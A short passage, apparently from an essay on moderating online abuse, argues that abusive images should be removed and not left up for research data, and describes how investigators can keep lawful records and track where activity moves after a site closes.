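This is a poor reason to leave abuse online, because doing so would harm the people in the pictures for the sake of better data. Investigators can save lawful records, such as text, dates and account names, before they report a site. They can also start watching other sites early. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could compare activity before and after the closure only because an archive had kept old 4chan threads and the other two sites still displayed their earlier posts. Ding and colleagues propose a shared database covering everything from training data and model hubs to payment companies, so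 that researchers can see where activity goes after a removal.
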